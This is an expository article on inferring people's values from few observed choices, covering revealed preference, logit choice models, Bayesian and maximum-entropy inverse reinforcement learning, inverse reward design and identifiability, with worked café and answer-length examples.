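# Inferring a user's or overseer's values from a few observed choices

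## The problem and a running example

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person cares about from what they do. It comes up nearly everywhere a machine serves people, because they rarely spell out their wishes in full. The evidence might be which drafts a user of a writing assistant kept, a few star ratings given to a film recommender, or a few corrections given to a household robot. Overseers of AI systems, who judge a system's outputs so that developers can train it, provide similar evidence through their verdicts. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference. A closely related method in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from observed behaviour, usually sequences of actions.

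The *chooser* is the user or overseer whose behaviour is recorded, and the *observer* is the system that tries to infer the chooser's values from that record.

### Little data, many possible preferences

The record can contain choices, comparisons or ratings. In a choice, the chooser takes one option and experiences the result. In a comparison, the chooser reports which of two options is better, usually without having to experience either. A rating assigns a number to a single option. The observer has to use this record to produce a *reward function*, a rule that gives each option or outcome a number for how much the chooser values it. A reward function covers options the chooser has never encountered, so it can rank two answers that a language model has just written, which a list of past clicks cannot do.

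Usually only a few choices are available for inferring a person's values. As *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, points out, every label requires the user to read and compare two answers, so even established users leave short histories and a new user comes with a handful of examples. In one test in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), the method gets 50 comparisons from each new user, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. The same paper uses PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, which had so few dialogues per person that the experimenters kept them all. The experiments in *FaST* (2025) start with 64 contexts in one dataset and 50 in another, then reduce the number to 32, 16 and 8.

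Fifty comparisons is a small number for learning what a person prefers. Ten answers can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, and in the worst case, a comparison rules out no more than half of the orders that remain. So no method of choosing questions can guarantee finding a person's full ranking in fewer than 22 comparisons, even if the person never makes a mistake. An assistant has to rank far more than ten answers, most of them to questions nobody has asked yet.

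One way to deal with the shortage is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward function to them. This works poorly when people's preferences conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example in which one user prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The pooled function scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither user. Other people's choices can still help if the observer treats them as evidence about what kinds of people there are, as in a mixture model, where each person belongs to one of several unobserved types.

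### Choice, preference, reward and value

A student asks an assistant how vaccines work. The assistant offers a long answer and a short one, and she keeps the long one. The claims "she prefers long answers", "long answers have higher reward for her" and "she values thoroughness" are easy to treat as equivalent, but they mean different things, and each assumes something beyond the one choice we observed.

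The click is the *choice*. It may have causes unrelated to taste, such as the long answer appearing first on the screen.

A *preference* is an attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats as a subjective comparative evaluation in which somebody ranks one thing against another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the word: being disposed to choose one option over another, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. The student might at once be disposed to click on long answers, enjoy short ones more, and judge the long ones better for her exam. An observer trying to infer "her preference" could then reasonably conclude that she prefers long answers or that she prefers short ones.

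Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourists, who hold that preferences merely redescribe behaviour, from mentalists, who hold that preferences are real though unobservable, much as electrons are. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports an objection by the economist Amartya Sen that also favours mentalism. He argues that to speak of behaviour "revealing" a preference already presupposes an inner state for it to reveal. If there is such a state, a given act may express it or hide it, since people sometimes act strategically. An observer that only has to predict the student's next click can ignore this dispute, but it matters for one that will act for her in situations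 where she has made no choices, because that observer has to infer something underlying her clicks that also applies to the new situations.

The *reward function* is part of the observer's model of the student, not something observed in her mind. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, AI researchers often lose sight of this and use "reward" to mean the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological learning signal, the usefulness of a state as a step towards something else, or a goal. It is safest to assume only that a reward function is a set of numbers that reproduces the person's choices reasonably well. These numbers also rank all the options, which the person may not do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe *preferential gaps*, pairs of options where someone prefers neither but does not consider them equal. For example, someone may have such a gap between a country that offers political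 freedom with a risk of poverty and one that offers the opposite. A reward function cannot represent this gap because two numbers must either be equal or have one larger than the other.

A *value*, finally, is something the person would stand by on reflection, and it usually comes with a reason. Suppose the student kept the long answer because it contained a worked example. An observer that has learned only "longer is better" will soon give her long answers padded with caveats, which fit her recorded choice but aren't what she wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. If so, an observer that doesn't know the reasons will extend the preferences to new options in ways the person would reject. People can also act against values they sincerely hold. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, attributes some of this to circumstances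 that constrain what people can do and to trade-offs against other values. Some of it may be uncertainty. Li cites two decision experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that do not fit standard models of rational preference.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, tends to overlook these differences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% never define "values" and 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. The second figure is probably higher than it would be for the whole field, because the sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works on training language models and other systems with human feedback, a method that usually relies on preference data. The first figure is harder to attribute to the sampling, since the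 papers claim to be about values.

### Revealed preference and random utility

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Someone who buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) lays out the proposal's testable consequences. Samuelson's weak axiom states that a consumer who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal one for y over x on another occasion. Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 also rules out longer loops, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Afriat considered a finite list of choices, which is what an observer actually has, and proved that some utility function (a numerical score, like a reward function) fits the list if and only if the list passes a slightly relaxed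 version of Houthakker's test. A short list passes easily, and a great many utility functions then fit it. *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?* (Blundell, 2005) addresses this weakness as one of two standard complaints about the theory: when the data pass, it yields no precise predictions, and when they fail, it doesn't explain how the person was irrational or how tastes had changed. Blundell argues that newer methods answer both complaints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that economists have largely not followed Samuelson in defining preference by choice.

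The axioms also don't allow for inconsistent choices. If the student takes the long answer on Monday and the short one on Tuesday, from the same pair, she has broken the weak axiom. Random utility models allow for this by splitting the utility of each option i into two parts, U(i) = v(i) + ε(i), where v(i) is the part the observer can account for and ε(i) covers everything the observer has no record of, such as that she was reading on her phone or that a friend was waiting. The chooser then takes the option with the highest total. The student need not be fickle, since her choices may look random only because the observer lacks this information. Transport planners use models of this family to predict whether commuters will drive or take the bus, and Daniel McFadden won the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for developing the theory behind them. The predictions depend on the distribution assumed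 for ε. If each ε is an independent draw from an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities take a simple form called the logit.

### The logit choice rule

A *choice rule* links a reward function to the probability of each choice. The *logit choice rule* makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(option c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r) over all the options on offer]

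Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and β, the *rationality parameter*, measures how reliably the chooser picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. With only two options, a and b, the rule reduces to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(a) − r(b)]))

so that only the difference in reward matters. Adding ten points to both options changes nothing. Machine-learning papers often call the general rule *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula in physics, and the two-option case the *Bradley–Terry model*. It is the usual starting point for reward models trained on pairs of answers.

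Many papers that use the rule describe it as a model of noisy rationality, in which people aim for the best option and sometimes miss. Under this interpretation, the student makes a mistake when she picks the option with the lower reward. Under the random utility interpretation of the same formula, she picks it for a reason that the observer failed to record. The observer can't tell from her clicks alone which interpretation is correct.

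### THOROUGH and BRIEF

The choice rule runs from values to choices, and the observer has to go the other way. Bayes' rule does the reversing. Let a *type*, written z, be one complete hypothesis about a chooser, fixing both what they value and how they choose. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each type before any choices come in, and updates it to a *posterior*:

P(z | choices) ∝ P(z) × P(first choice | z) × P(second choice | z) × …

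The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all types makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. A type gains probability when the observed choices are likely under that type.

To illustrate the rule, suppose an assistant gives its user two answers to each question, one longer than the other, and the user picks one. The observer considers only two types of user. THOROUGH picks the longer answer with probability 0.8, and BRIEF picks it with probability 0.2. Each type has a prior probability of 0.5.

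The logit rule converts these probabilities into reward differences, because it sets the odds on the longer answer equal to exp(β × reward difference). For THOROUGH those odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so with β = 1 the longer answer must be worth ln 4, about 1.39, more than the shorter one. For BRIEF it is worth 1.39 less.

Now the user picks the longer answer. The probability of that pick is 0.8 under THOROUGH and 0.2 under BRIEF, so it multiplies the odds on THOROUGH by 4. A second and a third pick of the longer answer each multiply the odds by 4 again.

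| Longer answers picked in a row | Odds on THOROUGH | Probability of THOROUGH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

Multiplying the probabilities of each choice gives the same figure. A THOROUGH user picks three longer answers in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, a BRIEF user does so with probability 0.008, and the ratio is 64. Picking a shorter answer divides the odds by 4, so two longer picks and one shorter pick leave them at 4 to 1, the same as after a single longer pick. Being nearly sure of the user's type doesn't make the next choice nearly certain. Even at 64 to 1, the chance that the user picks the longer answer next time is only about 79%, because THOROUGH users pick the shorter one a fifth of the time.

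### Three assumptions behind the 64 to 1

After three clicks, the observer has gone from ignorance to 98.5% confidence. That is very fast, mostly because of the calculation's assumptions.

The observer's calculation assumes that the choice rule is right. Suppose the assistant always puts the longer answer on top, and users of both types pick the top answer 80% of the time. Then a pick of the longer answer is equally likely under THOROUGH and BRIEF, so three such picks should leave the odds at 1 to 1. The observer, who multiplies by 4 for each pick, still arrives at 64 to 1. Multiplying also relies on the rule's assumption that, for a given type, each choice is independent of the others. If a user picks the longer answer once and then repeats the click out of habit, the three picks are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

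The calculation also assumes that the list of types is complete. The 64 to 1 ratio compares only THOROUGH with BRIEF. If we add a third type who doesn't care about length and picks at random, and give all three types equal prior probability, the same three clicks put THOROUGH at about 79% and the random type at about 19%. The problem is worse when a user fits none of the types, such as one who wants long answers about medicine and short ones about everything else. If the first three questions happen to be medical, the observer becomes almost certain of THOROUGH and starts giving long answers to questions about restaurant opening hours. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of its hypotheses matches the real case. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because the posterior probabilities add up to 1 even when every hypothesis is wrong.

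Finally, the method assumes that the person's values don't change. Bayes' rule, as applied here, weights a click from last spring the same as one from this morning. If the user was THOROUGH for three questions and has since become BRIEF, it takes three short picks in a row just to bring the odds back to even. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the 94 papers they reviewed as treating values as static, but that figure isn't very reliable, because their annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time.

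## Choosing a model of how values lead to choices

The logit rule, as applied to THOROUGH and BRIEF, covers a single choice between options the chooser can see. But a lot of behaviour is a sequence of choices. A taxi driver's turn onto a slow side street, for example, makes sense only because of where the street leads. To infer values from behaviour like this, an observer needs a model that links each step to the outcomes the chooser was after and allows for steps that aren't the best available.

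A walker leaves home every morning for coffee. The near café is one block away. The far café is three blocks away on the same street, so the walker has to pass the near one to reach it. Each block walked reduces the walker's reward by 1 unit. This morning the walker goes past the near café and has coffee at the far one.

### Finding rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They started from a *policy*, a rule that fixes what the chooser does in every situation, and asked which reward functions would make it optimal. The walker decides at the near café's door, where going in yields r(near) and walking on yields r(far) minus 2 for the remaining blocks. Walking on is therefore optimal whenever the far café is worth at least 2 more than the near one.

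The general condition has the same shape. Let r be the list of rewards for all states (the situations the chooser can be in), and let P_π hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy. P_a holds the same probabilities for some other action a. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, and I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

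(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r gives the total discounted reward that the policy collects starting from each state. The inequality therefore requires the policy's next step to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other step would lead to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh, derives the inequality from the definition of an optimal policy.

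If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Every action is optimal for someone who cares about nothing, including the effort of walking. Many less trivial reward functions also satisfy the condition. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. Suppose a café on the walker's street can be worth anything from 0 to 4. The separation, r(far) − 2 − r(near), is largest when the far café is worth 4 and the near one 0. So after one walk the observer concludes that the near café is worthless to the walker, although the walk gives no reason to believe this.

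In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) also object on practical grounds that the method needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get for states the person rarely visits. They add that in some problems the best and second-best actions are equally good, so there is no gap between them to maximise.

### Keeping a probability for every reward function

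With so many reward functions fitting the same behaviour, it makes sense to keep a probability for each. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the posterior

P(r | behaviour) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × [Q(s₁, a₁) + Q(s₂, a₂) + …])

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the chooser would collect, under r, by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Q therefore accounts for the walker's planning. Walking past the near café adds a block to the walk and yields nothing by itself, but its Q includes the reward from the coffee at the end.

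Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this exponential term ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. The café example shows one problem. A hypothesis that values both cafés 10 higher makes the exponential enormously larger, so the posterior shifts towards that hypothesis, even though passing one café for the other is no evidence about how much the walker likes coffee in general. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead use the logit rule at each step, with Q in place of the reward, so the extra 10 cancels.

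With the corrected rule, β = 1 and three equally likely hypotheses, the walker's choice at the near café's door gives the following.

| Hypothesis | Q of going in | Q of walking on | Probability of walking on | Posterior after 1 walk | Posterior after 5 such walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café (near worth 2, far worth 5) | 2 | 3 | 73.1% | 54.1% | 87.0% |
| Likes both equally (each worth 3) | 3 | 1 | 11.9% | 8.8% | under 0.1% |
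| Cares about nothing, including walking | 0 | 0 | 50% | 37.0% | 13.0% |

The all-zero hypothesis, which the optimality condition could never exclude, now implies that the walker is equally likely to enter the café or pass it. Each time the walker passes the café, this hypothesis becomes less probable relative to the first. After one walk, its probability has still risen from 33.3% to 37.0%, because the walk is much stronger evidence against the second hypothesis.

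When there are only a few choices, the inferred values depend heavily on the prior P(r). Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero for problems where most states don't matter, and one with peaks at both extremes for problems with a few goals. They also prove that their model contains Ng and Russell's older method as a special case. If the behaviour is optimal and fully known, that method gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours values near zero.

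Their experiments simulated choosers in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. Some choosers had not finished learning, and some looked ahead slightly less far than the problem's time horizon. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. But when Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried the method, they found that its result depended mostly on the reward function it started from, and that it improved on that function consistently but only slightly.

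Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also treat β as unknown and infer it along with the rewards. An observer that can separate a person's mistakes from their aims can recommend behaviour that serves those aims better than the person's own. If the walker's rare visits to the near café are mistakes, a robot sent to fetch coffee should never go there.

### Spreading probability over whole paths

The logit rule in the table applies at each decision in turn. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it once, to the entire path:

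P(path | w) = exp(w · f(path)) / [sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths]

The *features* f(path) are counts, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and the weights w measure how much the chooser values each one. The rationality parameter β no longer appears separately because it is included in the size of w.

The formula comes from a requirement and a tie-breaker. The requirement is that the model's average feature counts should match those of the observed paths. Many probability distributions satisfy it. Of these, Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than the matching demands, and that distribution has the exponential form above. To fit the weights, the observer maximises the sum of log P(path | w) over the observed paths. The slope of this objective is simple:

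observed feature counts − feature counts the model predicts

Suppose the walker goes to the far café on eight mornings out of ten. If the current weights make both trips equally good, the model predicts five far visits. That is fewer than the observed eight, so the weight on the far café rises until the model predicts eight. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the far trip must be worth ln 4 (about 1.39) more than the near trip, the same margin that THOROUGH has for longer answers. The two extra blocks lower the far trip's value by 2, so the far café's coffee must be worth about 3.39 more than the near café's.

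If the walker goes to the far café on all ten mornings, raising the weight brings the predicted number of visits closer to ten but never quite to ten, so the fitted weight grows without limit. This can easily happen with a new user, for whom the observer usually has only a handful of consistent choices. The observer then needs a prior, or a penalty on large weights, to get a finite answer.

Scoring whole paths instead of single steps changes the predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Scoring step by step gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because the traveller first chooses between two directions. Scoring whole paths gives each route a third. They consider the step-by-step result a defect because they think equally good routes should be equally likely.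 But if the two overlapping routes differ only in which pavement the traveller uses, most people would call them one route, and 50% for the separate route looks more sensible.

To test the model, Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described roads with 22 features and used a fifth of the usable trips (about 1,850) to fit a single set of weights for all the drivers. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips.

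| Model | Share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning (an earlier method) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step logit rule | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the step-by-step rule is statistically significant, but it is only one and a half percentage points of distance. Most of the improvement over "drivers take the fastest route" comes from learning any weights at all. The study also used far more data than an assistant gets from a new user, and the weights it produced reflect taxi drivers' collective preferences rather than any one driver's.

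### A written reward function as evidence

Sometimes the chooser writes a reward function down, as an engineer does when programming a robot. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the written function, which they call a *proxy*, is only evidence about what the designer wants, because designers write a function that works in the situations they have thought of. In the paper's example, an engineer prepares a robot for grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava, which the engineer had not considered.

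The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behaviour the proxy produces in the design setting)

Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights w. To see how the posterior handles missing terrain, suppose the robot in the design setting can reach its target over four squares of dirt or by a shortcut over two squares of grass. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1. The engineer writes a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt and gives lava a weight of 0 because she never thought about lava.

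If her true penalty for each grass square is 3, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −6, so with β = 1 she writes a proxy that leads over the dirt with probability 0.88. If grass has the same penalty as dirt, the dirt route is still worth −4 but the grass route is worth −2, and the probability is 0.12. Because her proxy leads over the dirt, the odds that she dislikes grass rise from even to 7.4 to 1.

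Now suppose the true value of a lava square is −10, 0 or +10, each with prior probability one third. Neither route contains lava, so her proxy is equally likely under all three hypotheses. The robot therefore learns nothing from the 0 she wrote for lava, and the probability of each hypothesis stays at one third.

Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. At deployment, it can cross three dirt squares and one lava square, or take a detour over six dirt squares. If it takes the proxy literally, the lava route scores −3 and the detour −6, so it drives into the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward does the same, because the lava's possible rewards of −10, 0 and +10 average to 0. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that acting on the average reward function minimises expected loss. This is correct given the prior, but it ignores the spread of possible rewards that the inference revealed.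 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the posterior. Because the lava route could be worth −13, their robot takes the detour.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, a giant pot of gold. Unlike expected-reward planning, worst-case planning also depends on where zero reward is set, so someone has to choose a baseline. Of the baselines they tried, the average features seen during training worked best.

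They tested the method in simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when no sensor was built to detect lava and the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the proxy scored the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, and the experimenters produced the proxies themselves, so we can't tell from the results whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a reward function for each environment and combines them as separate pieces of evidence.

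### One rule for many kinds of feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the logit rule to model acts that look very different, such as writing a reward function, pushing a robot's arm and picking one of two answers. The paper describes each act by its *choice set*, the options the person had, and its *grounding*, which links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for.

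| Feedback | What the person could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two behaviours | The behaviour picked |
| Demonstration | Perform any possible behaviour | The behaviour performed |
| Correction | Push the robot in any direction | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
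| Written reward function | Write any other reward function | What the robot does with it in the design setting |
| Praise or punishment | Give either one | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The off switch shows why the second question is needed. A button press has no reward of its own, but the observer can treat it as a choice of "stop here" over "carry on". It is then an ordinary comparison, and it lowers the estimated value of whatever the robot was about to do. Instructions work similarly. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with not moving at all, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so.

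The choice set also determines how strong the evidence is. In the THOROUGH and BRIEF example, suppose the user writes an answer herself, choosing among five lengths. Each step up in length adds 1.39 to the answer's value under THOROUGH and subtracts 1.39 under BRIEF. If she writes the longest version, the odds on THOROUGH rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, as much as after four picks of the longer answer in a row. But if her template only allowed the two longest versions, the correct factor is 4, and an observer that assumes she had all five will be far too confident in THOROUGH. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap packet, and a robot that concludes she likes paying more.

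To combine different kinds of feedback, the observer multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind because people may be more careful with some than with others. This again assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues add that the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is also informative. Someone who hits the off switch could have made a gentle correction instead, which suggests that the robot's plan was bad enough to need stopping.

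### Choosers with false beliefs or little self-control

So far we have assumed that mistakes are random and that big ones are rarer than small ones. People also make mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the far café is closed this morning and the walker doesn't know. With cafés worth 2 and 5 as before, walking on to the closed café is worth −2 and going into the near one is worth 2, so a chooser who knew the facts would walk on with probability 1.8%. An observer that assumes the walker knew will look for some other explanation, such as a love of walking.

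*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) includes such failings in the chooser model. The chooser plans using their own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the walker is 90% sure that the far café is open, walking on has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The model's probability that they walk on rises to 62%, so a walk to the closed café is no longer surprising.

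Their second addition is time-inconsistency. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most work in the field assumes exponential discounting, where each unit of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. A common hyperbolic formula divides the reward by 1 plus the delay. In an example with no walking cost and delay counted in blocks, the near café, one block from home, sells doughnuts worth 4, and the far one, two blocks further on, sells a good lunch worth 11. From home, the doughnuts are worth 4/2 = 2 and the lunch 11/4 = 2.75, so the walker sets out for lunch. At the near café's door, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the lunch 11/3, about 3.67, so the walker goes in. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal.

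Under the plain logit rule, that visit is evidence of a preference for doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues can explain it as temptation, but a single visit fits either explanation. A detour would help to distinguish them. Suppose a side street leads to the far café in four blocks without passing the doughnuts. A *naive* chooser, who doesn't foresee the change of mind, has no reason to take it. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees that taking the main street will end in doughnuts, valued at 2, and so takes the longer side street to lunch, valued at 11/5 = 2.2. Someone who preferred doughnuts would never take that detour, and someone who preferred lunch and wasn't prone to temptation would take the shorter main street to the café.

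Evans and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people saw the same choices as the model and judged what the chooser preferred. Like the model, participants attributed some choices to systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and their answers suggested they allowed for these when inferring preferences. This is evidence that the model resembles how people interpret each other. A harder test would be to use the model to infer the values of real choosers whose values are already known.

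More realistic models seem to help. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study that found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. But each addition to the model also gives the observer another way to explain the same few choices.

### Which model suits which data

Current systems rarely use these methods in their original form. Reward models for language assistants mostly learn from comparisons, using the two-option logit rule with a neural network in place of the weighted features. Training usually produces one best-fitting reward function instead of a posterior, largely because a posterior takes more computation. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and has to recompute the best policy whenever a step changes which policy is best.

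*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a posterior sampler that needs much simpler computation at each step, scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous environments. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, uses linear programming, as Ng and Russell did, to learn from both demonstrations and human feedback.

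For a new problem, the kind of record available narrows the choice of model considerably.

| Record | Model to start with | What the observer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Picks between options on a screen | Logit rule | The chooser considered every option shown |
| Many action sequences, such as driving routes | Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Which features matter, and where each action leads |
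| A few action sequences | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | A reasonable prior, and where each action leads |
| A written reward function | Inverse reward design | Which situations the designer had in mind |
| A mixture of corrections, stops and comparisons | Reward-rational choice | The choice set and grounding for each kind |
| Choices made under temptation or without key facts | A chooser model with beliefs and discounting | Something about what the person knew, or choices that separate temptation from taste |

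An assistant that offers two drafts belongs in the first row. If the user edits the drafts, the edits are corrections, and treating them as further choices between two drafts would lose most of the information in them. If she is also choosing late at night with a morning deadline, the last row may apply, but the assistant probably has no record of the deadline.

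## What one person's choices leave undetermined

Even an observer that has the right choice rule and can watch the same person indefinitely can't learn everything about her values. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it, and a reward function never quite meets that standard. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless when the choice rule is right, but when the rule is in doubt, the same choices can support opposite conclusions about what she wants.

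### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

The simplest change adds the same number k to every option:

r′(c) = r(c) + k

The logit rule depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant k to every option's reward doesn't change the predicted choices. In a sequence of choices, adding k to the reward at every step also changes nothing if the sequence never ends or always has the same length, but it can change the predictions for someone who can stop early. For example, adding 2 to the reward for each block of the walker's trip turns a penalty of 1 per block into a bonus of 1, which makes long routes attractive.

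Rescaling trades the size of the reward against the rationality parameter:

r′(c) = k × r(c) and β′ = β / k, for any positive k

A person's choices determine only the product β × r. A user who picks the longer answer 80% of the time could have a reward difference of 1.39 with β = 1, or a difference of 2.77 with β = 0.5, in which case she cares twice as much but chooses less carefully. She prefers the longer answer either way, so an assistant that serves only her doesn't need to know which is true. The difference matters when an assistant writes one answer for two people. If one picks longer answers 80% of the time and the other picks shorter ones 80% of the time, their preferences balance only if both have the same β, which can't be determined from their choices.

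*Potential shaping* applies to sequences. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The chooser gains Φ of a state on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. If Φ is zero wherever the sequence ends, these gains and losses cancel over the whole sequence except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the chooser does.

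If γ = 1 and Φ is 5 at the near café's doorway and 0 everywhere else, the walker gains 5 on reaching the doorway and loses 5 on leaving it, whether by going in or by walking on. We could read this as a walker who loves standing in the doorway and thinks less of both cafés.

| | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in the near café's doorway | 0 | 5 |
| Near café | 2 | −3 |
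| Far café | 5 | 0 |
| Whole trip to the near café (1 block) | 1 | 1 |
| Whole trip to the far café (3 blocks) | 2 | 2 |

Every trip passes the doorway, so both reward functions predict the same behaviour at every step, and watching any number of mornings on this street would not distinguish them.

Shifting reward between the chance outcomes of a single action also leaves a person's choices unchanged, provided the average stays the same. A walker who keeps ordering the surprise pastry, which is almond half the time and cherry the other half, might value almond at 4 and cherry at 0, or both at 2.

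### When the ambiguity matters

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling, and shifts of reward between chance outcomes that leave the expected reward unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines this with an earlier theorem that the complete behaviour of a chooser who follows the logit rule determines the reward up to potential shaping and such shifts. An observer who assumes the right rule and has unlimited data can therefore rank every policy correctly in the environment where they watched the chooser.

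A perfectly rational chooser reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes makes mistakes. If a user is offered a long, a medium and a short answer and always takes the long one, the observer never learns whether she prefers the medium answer to the short one. If she occasionally slipped, and did so more often toward answers she liked better, her slips would show which answer she ranks second.

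The guarantee holds only in the original environment. Suppose the city opens a path that reaches the far café in two blocks without passing the doorway. Under the original reward, the path is worth 5 − 2 = 3, which beats the 2 from walking along the street. Under the alternative it is worth 0 − 2 = −2, so an assistant that had settled on the alternative would tell the walker to keep to the street. The error comes from treating the lost 5 as a fact about the cafés, and no choice the walker made on the old street could have revealed it. Potential shaping itself does not cause the error, since an observer that subtracted the 5 only when the walker left the doorway would value the path correctly.

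Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy π. If the chooser follows a step-by-step logit rule with known β, the candidates are

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v(s′) over the states that a can lead to]

where v can be any function of the state. It represents how much future reward the chooser expects from each state, and the policy alone puts no limit on it. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free.

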